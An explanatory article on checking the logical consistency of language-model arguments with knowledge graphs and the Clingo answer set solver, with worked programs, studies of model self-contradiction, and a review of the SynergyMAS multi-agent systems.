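# Checking the logical consistency of language-model arguments with knowledge graphs and answer set programming

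## What the method joins together, and why

Consistency checking with a knowledge graph and answer set programming tests an argument that a language model has written in ordinary language. The knowledge graph is a database that supplies recorded facts about the people, drugs or contracts the argument mentions. A translation step rewrites the facts and the argument in a formal language, and a program called a solver checks whether the conclusion is consistent with the facts and the rest of the argument. If it isn't, the system reports the contradiction to the model, which tries again.

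Each part makes up for something the others lack. Language models can handle almost any subject and phrasing, but they have no built-in guard against contradiction. A solver detects any contradiction in the program it receives, but it cannot process English. The database supplies reliable, current facts about a particular patient or contract, which neither the model nor the solver has.

### The parts

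A language model is a neural network trained on a very large body of text to predict the next word or piece of a word. ChatGPT and Claude run on such models.

A knowledge graph is a database of entities and the named relations between them. For example, an entry might record that warfarin interacts with ibuprofen. A program gets facts from the graph by sending a graph query, written in a formal language such as Cypher or SPARQL. Fetching outside material when it is needed is called retrieval. With retrieval, the system doesn't have to rely on what the model learned in training, which may be out of date and will rarely include a particular patient's medication list.

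A logic program consists of facts and rules. A rule has a head and a body, and the head holds whenever the body does, as Rader and Russo (2025), in *A Survey of Neurosymbolic Answer Set Programming*, explain. In answer set programming (ASP), one branch of logic programming, a rule looks like this:

`may_take(P, D) :- has(P, C), treats(D, C), not blocked(P, D).`

The sign `:-` means "if", so the rule means that person P may take drug D if P has complaint C, D treats C, and the program cannot derive that D is blocked for P. The word `not` stands for default negation, which holds whenever the statement after it cannot be derived. This makes it easy to write general rules with exceptions. Rader and Russo report that researchers who pair language models with ASP choose ASP largely because it suits everyday knowledge, which often takes that form. Default negation also lets a new fact overturn an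 earlier conclusion, which never happens in classical logic.

The solver computes a program's answer sets. An answer set is a set of conclusions that satisfies every rule and contains only what the facts and rules support. A program may have one answer set, several, or none, in which case it is inconsistent. A constraint is a rule without a head, and it rules out every answer set that satisfies its body. Clingo is the most widely used solver for such programs.

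### Ana's headache

A language model generates the argument that ibuprofen treats headaches, that Ana has a headache, and that Ana may therefore take ibuprofen. A knowledge graph contains the facts that Ana takes warfarin, a blood thinner, and that warfarin interacts with ibuprofen. The rule used for the check allows a person to take a drug that treats their complaint unless it interacts with one they already take.

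1. The language model writes its argument.
2. A graph query asks which drugs Ana takes and whether any of them interacts with ibuprofen. It returns the two facts about warfarin.
3. The system translates the premises, the retrieved facts and the rule into a logic program. It adds a constraint that rejects any answer set in which "Ana may take ibuprofen" is missing.
4. Clingo runs the program. The interaction blocks ibuprofen, so the conclusion has no support, and the constraint removes the only answer set there was.
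5. The system hands the conflicting statements back to the model, which withdraws the advice or suggests another drug.

The model's three sentences were consistent with each other, but they omitted the fact that caused the problem. If the graph had held no entry for Ana's warfarin, the same program would have approved the ibuprofen, because default negation treats a missing interaction as no interaction. The third step is the most delicate because a mistake in translation gives the solver a different argument from the one the model wrote.

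### Four properties of an argument

"Logical" is loose praise for an argument and can mean at least four things: its premises are consistent with one another, its conclusion follows from them, its premises are true, or it is persuasive. True premises are always consistent with one another, but otherwise an argument can have one of these properties without having another.

A solver can test whether premises are consistent by loading them with the rules and checking whether any answer set exists. It can also test whether a conclusion follows by checking whether it appears in every answer set. The consistency test has to come first, because if a program has no answer set, any conclusion and its opposite both pass the second test trivially. Both results apply to the formal version of the argument, and they carry over to the English only if the translation keeps the meaning of the text.

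A solver cannot determine whether the premises are true. The pipeline checks whether they agree with the graph, and assumes the graph is right. Suppose Ana stopped taking warfarin last month and nobody updated the record. The solver will still flag ibuprofen, because the conflict follows logically from the outdated record.

*Towards Logically Consistent Language Models via Probabilistic Reasoning* (Calanzone, Teso and Vergari, 2024) shows that a model can be fairly consistent while scoring very low on factuality. The paper defines factuality as agreement with a knowledge base, and self-consistency as the absence of contradiction among a model's own answers. Calanzone, Teso and Vergari trained a small question-answering model on a limited set of facts, about nine in ten of which were labelled false, and the model learned to answer "false" to nearly everything. On new entities its factuality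 score (F1, which runs from 0 to 1) fell to 0.03, but its consistency score was 0.72 because it accepted few statements that could contradict each other.

Models that people might actually consult can also be consistent but wrong. In a medical case study, *The Consistency Dilemma in LLMs* (2026) links higher self-consistency to greater vulnerability to clinician-validated mistakes, even after adjusting for benchmark performance. A model that applies a wrong idea consistently makes the same mistake every time. A genuine contradiction always exposes an error, because two contradictory statements cannot both be true, but agreement does not show that the statements are correct.

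How persuasive an argument is depends on what readers accept and infer, which a logic program does not represent. Chan, Gaizauskas and Zhao (2026), in *Logical Soundness is not a Reliable Criterion for Neurosymbolic Fact-Checking with LLMs*, use examples to show that a formal check can approve a misleading claim. They call a claim sound if it follows validly from true premises. Suppose it is true that tariffs for France will go up 10%. It follows that tariffs for either France or some other European countries will go up 10%, because "A or B" is true whenever A is. A solver would therefore accept the second sentence, but most people who read it will infer that other countries may face the increase, which the premise does not support. Chan and colleagues base their argument on existing work in cognitive science and linguistics, and they did not measure how often working systems approve such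 sentences.

### How often models contradict themselves

A consistency check is useful partly because language models contradict themselves. The study closest to the method, *Logical Consistency of Large Language Models in Fact-Checking* (Ghosh, Hasan and colleagues, 2024), takes facts from knowledge graphs and combines them with "not", "and" and "or". It defines consistency by comparing a model's answer to the combined question with its answers to the parts, regardless of whether those answers are correct. If a model accepts p, it must reject "not p". It must accept "p and q" exactly when it accepts both p and q, and "p or q" exactly when it accepts at least one of them.

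The models lacked logical consistency, particularly on complex questions, even though they received relevant facts from the graph along with each question. Ignorance is therefore an unlikely explanation for the contradictions. Fine-tuning (further training on examples of the task) improved consistency. Ghosh and colleagues tested only Llama 2 and Gemma models, and both families are now old. The survey *Empowering LLMs with Logical Reasoning* (Cheng, Li and colleagues, 2025) cites a blatant contradiction from a Llama 2 model, which answered "true" both when asked whether an albatross is an organism and when asked whether an albatross is not an organism.

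Newer models do better, though unevenly. In *Controlled Reformulation Testing for Logical Consistency in Large Language Models*, Gu and Chen (2026) wrote 350 families of five questions each and tested models on them in April 2026. Each family has a base question and four rewordings whose correct answers follow from the base answer, for instance by double negation or the contrapositive, which turns "if it is raining, the ground is wet" into "if the ground is not wet, it is not raining". A family counts as consistent only if the model answers all five questions correctly.

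| Model | Base questions correct | Families fully correct |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4-mini | 98.9% | 60.3% |
| GPT-5.4-mini, high reasoning effort | 96.0% | 85.4% |
| GPT-5.4 | 98.9% | 86.6% |
| GPT-5.4, high reasoning effort | 92.9% | 86.6% |
| o4-mini | 98.6% | 96.9% |

The 60.3% looks worse than it is, because a single wrong answer among the five questions counts as a failure. A model that answered each question correctly about nine times in ten, independently, would score about the same. The pattern of errors is more informative. GPT-5.4-mini stayed consistent in 98.7% of cases when only the grammar changed, from active to passive voice, but in 72.4% when the rewording was a contrapositive. So the difficulty is with the logic, not unfamiliar phrasing.

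The measure also counts excessive caution as inconsistency. With high reasoning effort, GPT-5.4 wrongly answered "Cannot be determined" to 119 of the 250 questions about "all" and "some". This is a milder fault than answering both yes and no. Without this category, the model's family score would have been 97.7%.

Some recent commercial models still have trouble with negation. In *How Do LLMs Change Predictions Under Negation?*, Yoon, Lim and colleagues (2026) asked models pairs of questions such as "What is the capital of Spain?" and "What is not the capital of Spain?". When a model answered the plain question correctly, it gave the same answer to the negated one 37% to 71% of the time, depending on the model. The rate was 52% for GPT-5.6 Luna and about 40% for Claude Sonnet 5. The open models repeated an answer more often when they were more confident in it. The negated questions are strange,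 and a person might well take them for typing errors, so the percentages are weak evidence about ordinary arguments. They are still relevant to this method, because it relies on a model to handle words like "not" and "unless" when turning a rule into a logic program.

The strongest evidence on the other side comes from *Latent Coherence* (Potash, 2026), which tested whether seven models' probability estimates fit together. Suppose a news source is either careful or careless, and nobody knows which. The probability that its report is true must then equal a weighted average of the probability if the source is careful and the probability if it is careless. Potash asked for each number in a separate conversation and compared the model's direct estimate with the one computed from its other answers. For GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5, the two differed by less than two percentage points on average.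 Claude Haiku 5.5, Gemini 3.8 Flash and DeepSeek V4-Pro had larger gaps, which persisted when Potash reworded the questions.

In all seven models, larger gaps went with larger errors against the known correct probability, with rank correlations between 0.40 and 0.62. This is partly arithmetic, since two different estimates of one quantity cannot both be right. The result is still encouraging for consistency checks, because they can identify doubtful answers without access to the correct ones.

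Pres, Li and colleagues (2026) argue in the position paper *It's Time to Optimize LLMs for Self-Consistency* that models contradict themselves because developers train and evaluate them one answer at a time. An objective that scores each answer separately doesn't measure whether two answers are consistent with each other. This explanation is plausible, and they propose training objectives that score groups of related answers.

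The measurements suggest that the best current models seldom contradict themselves on short, self-contained questions, while smaller and cheaper ones still do. None of these studies counted contradictions inside long arguments, where a checker would mostly be used. The argument for consulting a graph does not depend on models contradicting themselves, however. Ana's case involves no self-contradiction, and even a perfectly coherent model could recommend ibuprofen to a patient whose prescriptions it has never seen.

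### Where the idea came from

Researchers began adding formal checks to language models in 2021. Nye and colleagues had GPT-3 propose the next sentence of a story, translated each proposal into formal facts, and discarded those that contradicted the story so far. In the same year Kassner and colleagues built BeliefBank, which, as Cheng and colleagues describe it, stores a model's answers and uses a solver to flip those that conflict with the others. Both systems applied logic after the model had answered. Calanzone and colleagues point out that relying on a solver in this way requires it to be available whenever the model answers, which can add computation to every reasoning step.

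By 2023 several groups had built systems in which a solver did the main reasoning. In the common pattern Cheng and colleagues describe, a language model translates the problem into a formal language, a solver finds the answer, and a language model puts that answer back into words. LINC, by Olausson and colleagues, translated problems into first-order logic, the standard logic of "all" and "some". Logic-LM, by Pan and colleagues, used four formal languages for different kinds of problem. In *Coupling Large Language Models with Logic Programming for Robust and General Reasoning from Text*, Yang, Ishay and Lee used GPT-3 to turn sentences into facts for an answer set program, so their system is the closest predecessor of the Clingo pipelines.

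These systems mostly worked on puzzles and test questions whose text supplied the facts needed. Ana's question does not, and neither do most questions in medicine or law, so later systems added retrieval from a knowledge graph. Some of them check answers without any logic program. In *What Does an Ontology Catch?* (2026), a language model answers a question by writing a SPARQL query. The system then checks the answer using the graph's ontology, a machine-readable account of what kinds of entities the graph contains and how they are related. If the check flags the answer, the model gets one retry. An ontology of that kind can record that drugs interact with drugs, but the rule that Ana may take ibuprofen unless it interacts with something she already takes is a default with an exception, which answer set programming handles well.

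## How an answer set solver reaches its verdict

When Clingo checks an argument, the result depends on which answer sets the program has. An answer set has an exact mathematical definition, which a reader can apply by hand to a small program. Clingo is part of Potassco, the University of Potsdam's collection of tools for answer set programming.

### The language

Programs consist of atoms, which are simple statements such as `takes(ana, warfarin)`. Here `takes` is a predicate, and `ana` and `warfarin` are constants, which stand for particular things. A name with a capital first letter is a variable, so `takes(P, D)` covers any person and any drug. Potassco's *Basics*, part of the guide to Clingo 6, lists four ways of building a program from atoms:

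| Form | Example | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| Fact | `a.` | `a` is true in every answer set |
| Rule | `a :- b, not c.` | `a` is true if `b` is true and the program cannot derive `c` |
| Constraint | `:- a, b.` | no answer set contains both `a` and `b` |
| Choice rule | `{ a } :- b.` | if `b` is true, an answer set may include `a` or leave it out |

In Potassco's example of a choice rule, `{ fly(X) } :- bird(X).` lets each bird fly or not, and the constraint `:- fly(X), penguin(X).` excludes flying penguins. With two birds, Tweety and the penguin Tux, the program has two answer sets. Tweety flies in one, and neither bird flies in the other.

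Besides default negation, the language has strong negation, written `-a`, which holds only when the program can derive that `a` is false. *Classical Negation in Logic Programs and Disjunctive Databases* (Gelfond and Lifschitz, 1991) added it so that programs could deal with incomplete information. A program may derive neither `a` nor `-a`, which leaves the matter open, but no answer set can contain both, because the solver automatically adds the constraint `:- a, -a.`, as Potassco's *Introduction* explains. Suppose a hospital database lists warfarin among Ana's drugs, but her doctor writes that Ana does not take it. A program that contains both `takes(ana, warfarin)` and `-takes(ana, warfarin)` has no answer set.

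Clingo rejects a rule unless each of its variables appears in a positive condition, meaning one without `not`. For example, it rejects `may_take(P, D) :- not contraindicated(P, D).` because nothing in the rule limits P to people or D to drugs.

The order of the rules, and of the conditions inside a rule, doesn't affect the answer sets, which is convenient for a system that assembles its program from retrieved facts and translated sentences. Order can matter in Prolog, an older logic programming language. *Answer Set Programming*, a 2009 primer by Eiter, Ianni and Krennwallner, gives a Prolog program for reversing lists in which swapping two conditions can make a query run forever.

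### What makes a set of conclusions an answer set

A program without negation or constraints is easy to evaluate. The solver starts with the facts, applies every rule whose body holds, and repeats until it derives nothing new. The result is the program's least model, the smallest set of atoms that satisfies all the rules.

Default negation gets in the way of this procedure. Whether `not c` holds depends on everything the program can derive, and nobody knows that until the derivation is finished. Gelfond and Lifschitz found a way round the problem in 1988. In *The Stable Model Semantics for Logic Programming*, they start from a guess at the final result and then test it. Take a program P without variables and any set M of atoms:

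1. Delete every rule that has a condition `not c` where c belongs to M.
2. Delete the `not` conditions from all the remaining rules.

The rules that remain form the reduct of P with respect to M. The reduct contains no negation, so it has a least model. If that least model is exactly M, then M is an answer set. In symbols, the reduct is

$$P^M = \{\, a \leftarrow b_1,\dots,b_m \;\mid\; (a \leftarrow b_1,\dots,b_m,\ \text{not } c_1,\dots,\text{not } c_n) \in P \text{ and no } c_i \in M \,\}$$

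and M is an answer set of P if and only if M is the least model of $P^M$. Any constraints apply afterwards, to the answer sets that pass this test.

Gelfond and Lifschitz, quoting the logician Robert Moore, describe answer sets as "possible sets of beliefs that a rational agent might hold". An agent who believes c can discard any rule that requires `not c` as useless, while an agent who does not believe c can delete the condition `not c` from the rules because it is trivially satisfied. If the simplified rules lead back to exactly the beliefs the agent started with, the set is stable, which is why answer sets are also called stable models.

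The definition excludes circular support. Drug interactions go both ways, so a programmer might add the rule `interacts(D, E) :- interacts(E, D).` Suppose the program contains no interaction facts. Classical logic still permits a set in which warfarin interacts with ibuprofen and ibuprofen with warfarin, since each statement supports the other and the rule is satisfied. But the rule has no negation, so taking the reduct leaves it unchanged. Its least model is empty, so the only answer set contains no interactions. This helps when checking arguments, because a conclusion cannot be used as a premise to support itself.

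### Ana's headache as a Clingo program

Ana's case needs four facts and two rules. The predicate `contraindicated` has the same role as `blocked` in the earlier example, but it now has its own rule.

```
has(ana, headache).
treats(ibuprofen, headache).
takes(ana, warfarin).
interacts(warfarin, ibuprofen).

contraindicated(P, D) :- takes(P, E), interacts(E, D).
may_take(P, D) :- has(P, C), treats(D, C), not contraindicated(P, D).
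```

To apply the definition, put constants in place of the variables. Only two of the resulting rules matter, because all the others need something like `has(warfarin, ana)`, which nothing in the program supports:

```
contraindicated(ana, ibuprofen) :-
    takes(ana, warfarin), interacts(warfarin, ibuprofen).
may_take(ana, ibuprofen) :-
    has(ana, headache), treats(ibuprofen, headache),
    not contraindicated(ana, ibuprofen).
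```

Every answer set must contain the four facts. It remains to decide whether it also contains `contraindicated(ana, ibuprofen)` and `may_take(ana, ibuprofen)`, which leaves four candidates for M:

| M contains the facts and | The `may_take` rule in the reduct | The least model contains the facts and | Answer set? |
|---|---|---|---|
| nothing else | stays, without its `not` condition | both atoms | no |
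| `may_take` | stays, without its `not` condition | both atoms | no |
| `contraindicated` | goes | `contraindicated` | yes |
| both atoms | goes | `contraindicated` | no |

So the program has a single answer set, in which ibuprofen is contraindicated for Ana and nothing permits it. Clingo prints the set's five atoms, followed by the word SATISFIABLE. That word means only that an answer set exists, not that Ana may take ibuprofen. The verdict on the ibuprofen depends on the constraint that the system adds for the conclusion.

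If `takes(ana, warfarin)` is deleted, the program can no longer derive the contraindication. The candidate set M now consists of the three remaining facts and `may_take(ana, ibuprofen)`. The reduct keeps the `may_take` rule without its `not` condition, and the reduct's least model is M. M is therefore an answer set, and Ana may take ibuprofen. Restoring the warfarin fact removes that permission. This kind of reasoning is nonmonotonic, meaning that old conclusions may no longer follow when new facts are added.

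Replacing `not contraindicated(P, D)` with `-contraindicated(P, D)` makes the rule stricter: it permits a drug only if the program can derive that the drug is *not* contraindicated. Ana's program can't derive this, so she gets no permission, whether or not warfarin is on her list. A gap in the records leads to a refusal instead of a permission. With a database that lists only known interactions, the rule would refuse every drug, because the program could never derive that a drug is not contraindicated.

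### Programs with two answer sets, and programs with none

Ana's program has exactly one answer set because its rules come in layers. A solver can work out `contraindicated` before `may_take` because `contraindicated` does not depend on `may_take`. Gelfond and Lifschitz show that every program layered this way has a unique stable model, although a constraint can still remove it.

The layering fails if two atoms each depend on the absence of the other:

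```
a :- not b.
b :- not a.
```

If M is {a}, the reduct omits the rule for `b` and turns the rule for `a` into a fact. Its least model is {a}, so {a} is an answer set, and by symmetry so is {b}. The empty set is not an answer set, because its reduct contains both atoms as facts. The set {a, b} is not one either, because its reduct is empty. The program expresses a free choice between `a` and `b`. Potassco shows how to rewrite a choice rule as a pair of rules like these.

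The one-rule program `a :- not a.` has no answer set, because neither candidate M equals the least model of its reduct. If M is empty, the reduct contains the fact `a`, so its least model is {a}. If M is {a}, the reduct is empty, so its least model is empty.

In 1988 Gelfond and Lifschitz treated their definition as not applying to either program, because they wanted each program to have one correct set of answers. Such programs later became useful in answer set programming, where programmers write a program so that each answer set is a solution to a problem. If there are several answer sets, the problem has several solutions, and if there are none, it cannot be solved.

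Constraints work the same way as `a :- not a`. Potassco rewrites the ban on flying penguins as `fail :- fly(X), penguin(X), not fail.` If a penguin flies, `fail` can be derived only when it is absent, so no answer set contains a flying penguin.

A programmer can also create a loop like this by accident. Suppose that a patient with a headache takes ibuprofen unless the doctor objects, and that the doctor objects whenever the patient takes ibuprofen:

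```
headache.
ibuprofen :- headache, not objection.
objection :- ibuprofen.
```

In classical logic these statements are compatible, because the doctor may object while the patient takes nothing. As a program they have no answer set. If the doctor does not object, the program derives `ibuprofen` and from that an objection. If the doctor objects, the program cannot derive `ibuprofen`, which is the only support for the objection. Clingo can therefore report UNSATISFIABLE even when the statements in an argument do not contradict one another, so someone has to make sure that the rules contain no such loop.

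If a program has several answer sets, there are two ways for a conclusion to follow from it. An atom is a skeptical consequence if it belongs to every answer set, and a credulous consequence if it belongs to at least one. Many authors use the terms cautious and brave for the same distinction, among them *Cautious Reasoning in ASP via Minimal Models and Unsatisfiable Cores*. For example, suppose a doctor will give a patient either paracetamol or codeine, and both relieve pain:

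```
paracetamol :- not codeine.
codeine :- not paracetamol.
relief :- paracetamol.
relief :- codeine.
```

Relief is a skeptical consequence here, while paracetamol and codeine are only credulous ones. Ana's program has a single answer set, so its skeptical and credulous consequences are the same.

By default, as Potassco notes, Clingo computes only one answer set, so a conclusion in its output may be merely credulous, meaning that it holds in some answer sets but not all. Adding 0 to the command makes Clingo list every answer set, which shows whether the conclusion is skeptical, meaning that it holds in all of them, but 30 independent choices produce more than a billion answer sets. Clingo's cautious mode avoids the full list. It starts from one answer set, looks for others that lack some of its atoms, and drops those atoms until only the skeptical consequences remain.

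### Grounding

Clingo works in two stages. First, a component named gringo replaces the rules with versions that contain no variables, a step called grounding. Then another component, clasp, searches for answer sets.

The simplest way to ground a program is to substitute every constant for every variable. Ana's program has four constants and two rules with three variables each, which makes 4³ = 64 instances per rule, or 128 in total. Only two of them can ever apply. Gringo avoids building most of the useless instances by working up from the facts. It tracks the atoms that might be true and builds a rule instance only if all its positive conditions are among them. It also deletes conditions that certainly hold and rule instances that can never apply.

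In Ana's case, gringo derives the contraindication as a fact and discards the `may_take` rule, so clasp has nothing left to solve. Grounders of this type fully evaluate any program without cycles through negation, as Beiser, Woltran and Hecher (2025) explain in *Automated Hybrid Grounding Using Structural and Data-Driven Heuristics*. A user can see gringo's output by adding the option `--text`, which is described in *guide 2.0*, Potassco's manual for earlier versions of Clingo.

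Grounding takes a lot of time and memory when a rule has several variables and many combinations of constants are possible. A rule with k variables has up to nᵏ instances over n constants. The rule for `contraindicated` has three variables, so over 1,000 constants it has up to 1,000³, or a billion, instances. A fourth variable would raise the maximum to a trillion. Even at ten bytes per instance, a billion instances would fill ten gigabytes, the memory limit that Beiser and colleagues set in their experiments.

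How close a program comes to the limit depends on its facts. If Ana takes five drugs and each interacts with 200 others, the rule for `contraindicated` has 1,000 instances, however many other drugs exist. Beiser and colleagues give the example of a constraint that forbids triangles in a network. A chain of 100 points contains no triangles, so standard grounding produces no instances of the constraint. If the network links every point to every other, the number of instances grows roughly as the cube of the number of points. Choice rules tend to add instances, because the grounder has to allow for every atom that a choice might make true.

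Beiser and colleagues build on a method that grounds each condition of a rule separately and uses the search to check that the conditions fit together. For a constraint, the size of the grounding then depends on the largest number of places in any one predicate, not on the number of variables in the rule. With 1,000 points, the triangle constraint shrinks from about a billion instances to about a million. On the chain of 100 points, however, this method produces roughly 10,000 instances where standard grounding produces none, and it makes the search harder. Their prototype therefore estimates both sizes and picks a method for each rule. It beat the standard grounders on problems where grounding was the obstacle and came close to them on problems where the search was the obstacle.

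Arithmetic can make grounding endless. Given `day(0).` and `day(N+1) :- day(N).`, gringo would keep generating days forever. *ASPeRiX, a First Order Forward Chaining Approach for Answer Set Computing* (2015) describes a program whose grounding is infinite even though its only answer set has two atoms.

A system that retrieves only the facts about one patient and a few drugs will usually stay far from these limits. Loading an entire medical knowledge graph into the program is riskier, especially if the rules have many variables.

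### Search and its cost

When grounding leaves some atoms undecided, clasp has to search. Thirty undecided atoms allow more than a billion candidate sets, so testing the reduct for each one would be hopeless in a program of any size. According to Potassco, clasp mainly relies on conflict-driven nogood learning, a technique that had already proved successful in programs that test whether a logical formula can be true. A nogood is a combination of truth values that cannot occur in any answer set. The following program gives the idea:

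```
a :- not b.
b :- not a.
c :- a.
d :- a.
:- c, d.
```

1. The solver picks an undecided atom and assumes a value for it, say that `a` is true.
2. It works out the consequences. Both `c` and `d` must be true, which violates the constraint.
3. It traces the conflict back to its cause, finds that `a` alone is responsible, and records "`a` is true" as a nogood.
4. It withdraws the assumption. The nogood now forces `a` to be false, so `b` is true, `c` and `d` are false, and {b} is an answer set.

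The nogood saves very little work in a program this small, but if 29 other atoms were still open, it would eliminate half a billion candidates at once. When clasp meets a conflict that depends on no assumption, the program has no answer set, and Clingo reports UNSATISFIABLE. That result covers every candidate, including the many that clasp never examined individually. The third possible result is UNKNOWN, which according to *guide 2.0* appears if the run stops early. A checking system should count it as neither a pass nor a failure.

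Deciding whether a ground program has an answer set is NP-complete for programs made of the kinds of rule described here. A computer can test a given candidate quickly by building the reduct and computing its least model, but the time every known method needs to find an answer set grows exponentially with the number of atoms in the worst case. The credulous test is also NP-complete, while the skeptical test is coNP-complete. A conclusion fails the skeptical test if even one answer set lacks it, so confirming that it passes means showing that no such answer set exists.

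Variables raise the worst case further because, as *Catching the Ouroboros* (2010) points out, the ground program can be exponentially larger than the original. The exponential growth comes from adding variables to the rules. If the rules stay fixed and only the number of facts increases, the ground program grows polynomially.

Solving is hard only when a program involves many choices that affect one another. Checks like Ana's involve no such choices, since they apply layered rules and exceptions to retrieved facts. Their running time is polynomial in the size of the ground program, so it will depend much more on the number of facts and the number of variables per rule than on the search.

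## Two complete systems built on Clingo: SynergyMAS and its successor

Clingo's result applies only to the program it receives, so a check is of little use unless the system calls the solver at the right moment and loads the right statements. Two systems from Warsaw University of Technology do this differently. SynergyMAS, described in Kostka and Chudziak's *Synergizing Logical Reasoning, Knowledge Management and Collaboration in Multi-Agent LLM System* (2024), calls Clingo when a database search returns too little. A later system by the same researchers runs Clingo on an agent's stated beliefs before the agent acts.

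SynergyMAS and its successor are multi-agent systems, in which several language models with different roles work on a problem by exchanging messages. An agent is a model together with its role, memory and tools.

### How SynergyMAS answers a question

A "boss" agent hands out tasks to specialists and decides after each answer what should happen next. The specialists can search a collection of documents about their own profession, and the web if the collection has nothing relevant. They also share a knowledge graph, which starts to fill as soon as they talk:

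1. After each agent's answer, a function called `add_to_kb` picks out the relevant data and writes it into a graph in Neo4j, a graph database.
2. When an agent needs information later, it sends a question in ordinary language to a second function, `query_knowledge_base`.
3. A language model translates the question into Cypher, and the query runs on the graph.
4. If the query returns enough data to pass a preset threshold, the system puts the data into words and gives it to the agent. Clingo plays no part.
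5. If the query returns less than that, a language model translates the question into an answer set program. It has up to three attempts to produce valid code, which Clingo then runs.
6. The system translates Clingo's output back into words for the agent.

Kostka and Chudziak preferred GPT-4o to GPT-3.5 Turbo because it did better in their tests, though they give no figures. A short overview in the same paper describes a simpler flow, in which retrieved data always goes on to the solver. The six steps above are probably closer to the actual software, since *Towards Cognitive Synergy in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (Kostka and Chudziak, 2025) describes the same fallback.

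In this design the solver fills gaps in retrieval. It does not check every conclusion, and it may miss cases where a check would help. For example, one agent might report that a feature is finished while another reports that it isn't. Both reports go into the graph, so a question about the feature retrieves two records instead of one. The result is therefore more likely to pass the threshold and bypass Clingo. The agent then receives both reports as text and has to notice the contradiction itself.

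The threshold is also a crude test of whether retrieval succeeded, because it measures how much data came back, not whether the data answers the question. One record is enough to answer "Who is working on the login page?", while fifty records about the page may not include the name. If a faulty Cypher query returns nothing, the system calls the solver even when the graph already holds the answer.

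Clingo can derive new conclusions from facts and rules, but it cannot supply a fact that is missing from the graph. Default negation may then produce a wrong answer, as it would for Ana if the graph did not mention her warfarin.

The SynergyMAS graph records what the agents themselves said, whereas a medical knowledge graph records facts that someone collected independently of the conversation. If an agent invents a sales figure, `add_to_kb` can store it, and a later query will return it as a fact. Even if a solver checked every answer against this graph, it would mostly test whether the agents agreed with their own earlier statements.

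### The ImplementFeatureX example in Clingo

To illustrate the solver step, Kostka and Chudziak use a software project in which ImplementFeatureX is a task that belongs to Alice. They add a rule that every task assigned to Alice is complete, and ask whether ImplementFeatureX is complete. They write the rule in standard logical notation, which Clingo does not accept, but the example is easy to rewrite:

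```
task(implement_feature_x).
assigned(implement_feature_x, alice).
completed(T) :- task(T), assigned(T, alice).
```

The program has one answer set. It contains the two facts and `completed(implement_feature_x)`, so the answer is yes.

The names must start with a lowercase letter because a capital would make them variables, as Potassco explains. `task(ImplementFeatureX).` would mean that everything is a task. Clingo rejects the line with an error because nothing limits what the variable can stand for. This mistake does little harm, since the language model can try again.

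A capital letter inside the rule is more dangerous. Suppose the model corrects both facts but leaves Alice's name as it was:

```
completed(T) :- task(T), assigned(T, Alice).
```

`Alice` is now a variable in a positive condition, which satisfies Potassco's safety requirement, so Clingo runs the program without an error. But the rule now covers every task assigned to anybody. If Bob has a task called `write_tests`, the program concludes that it is complete. A syntax check cannot find this error, so it does not trigger the system's remaining attempts. Putting names in double quotes, as in `"Alice"`, also solves the problem, provided the whole program does so. Clingo treats `"Alice"` and `alice` as different terms, so a rule about one will not match a fact about the other.

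The rule is doubtful even when the syntax is right. People don't usually finish a task the moment they receive it, but Clingo would report the feature complete on the day Alice got it.

The example also cannot show how a contradiction comes to light. Its program has no negation and no constraints, and a program of that kind always has exactly one answer set. Something in the program has to conflict with the conclusion. If a tester reports that the feature is not finished, the translation could add this line:

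```
-completed(implement_feature_x).
```

The program then has no answer set, and Clingo reports UNSATISFIABLE. This result depends on the translator using strong negation. A translator might just as naturally write `unfinished(implement_feature_x).`, and then both statements will appear in the same answer set unless another rule connects `unfinished` with `completed`.

### What the SynergyMAS evaluations measured

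Kostka and Chudziak tried SynergyMAS on one case, the development of an energy management system for smart homes. Four agents played a product manager, a market research analyst, a product designer and a sales manager. The researchers compared SynergyMAS's analysis with three from GPT-4o: one with an ordinary prompt, one with chain-of-thought prompting (the model writes out its reasoning), and one with tree of thoughts (it explores several lines of reasoning).

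They compared the four analyses qualitatively, under headings such as structure and analytical depth. They judged that SynergyMAS produced the deepest analysis and the most thorough account of the competition, but that it organized the material inconsistently and repeated some conclusions.

None of this measures logical consistency. The researchers did not count contradictions in any of the analyses, and they don't report whether or how often SynergyMAS called Clingo. The system also had four agents, a document collection and web search, any of which could explain a deeper analysis. Kostka and Chudziak conclude that their approach "significantly enhances performance and adaptability", but one case and an unscored comparison are weak evidence for that claim.

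Their 2025 test was quantitative, but it did not compare results with and without the solver. A team of agents had to advise a technology company on how to invest 12 million dollars in edge computing, quantum computing and blockchain. Only one agent, which merged the others' contributions, could use the graph and Clingo. The researchers switched two other features on and off: theory of mind, which here meant instructions to predict what the other agents would argue, and a critic agent that challenged the team's reasoning.

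A language model graded the conversations. With both features on, the final recommendation addressed 48.75% of the risks the agents had identified, compared with none when both were off. The graph and solver were available in all four versions, so comparing the versions does not measure their effect. Kostka and Chudziak describe the tool's influence as small and attribute this to the short conversations. The critic, another language model, checked for logical consistency from one turn to the next.

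### The successor: checking beliefs before acting

The successor, described in *Evaluating Theory of Mind and Internal Beliefs in LLM-Based Multi-agent Systems* (Kostka and Chudziak, 2025), uses Clingo for that job. Kostka and Chudziak first published the paper in conference proceedings in November 2025 and posted it online in March 2026.

An agent's reply can have four parts: its own beliefs about the situation, its expectations about the other agents, a message to the team, and an action. The first two are private. Before the action takes effect, the system checks the agent's own beliefs:

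1. A language model translates them into an answer set program.
2. Clingo tests the program against preset constraints and what the agent already knows.
3. If the program is inconsistent, the system uses a binary search to find a smallest group of statements that causes the conflict.
4. A language model explains the conflict in words.
5. The agent rewrites its beliefs and submits its reply again. It has up to three attempts.

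The agents work in a simulated city, whose map makes a convenient example. District 1 connects to districts 2 and 3, and both of those connect to district 4. Suppose an agent writes that it is in district 2 and will go straight to district 3. One possible translation is:

```
at(d2).
move(d3).

road(d1, d2).  road(d1, d3).  road(d2, d4).  road(d3, d4).
linked(X, Y) :- road(X, Y).
linked(Y, X) :- road(X, Y).

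:- at(X), move(Y), not linked(X, Y).
```

The constraint forbids a move between districts without a direct road. No road links districts 2 and 3, so the program has no answer set. The two beliefs conflict under the city's rules, and removing either one restores consistency. The agent can then be told that it cannot reach district 3 in one move, and it can plan to go through district 1 or 4 instead.

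The successor comes much closer to a real consistency check than SynergyMAS does, because it runs Clingo whether or not a search returned too little. But it has no Neo4j graph, and its agents rely on their observations, a shared record of messages and their private notes. Together the two systems contain the parts of the pipeline, but neither combines a graph query with a check of every conclusion.

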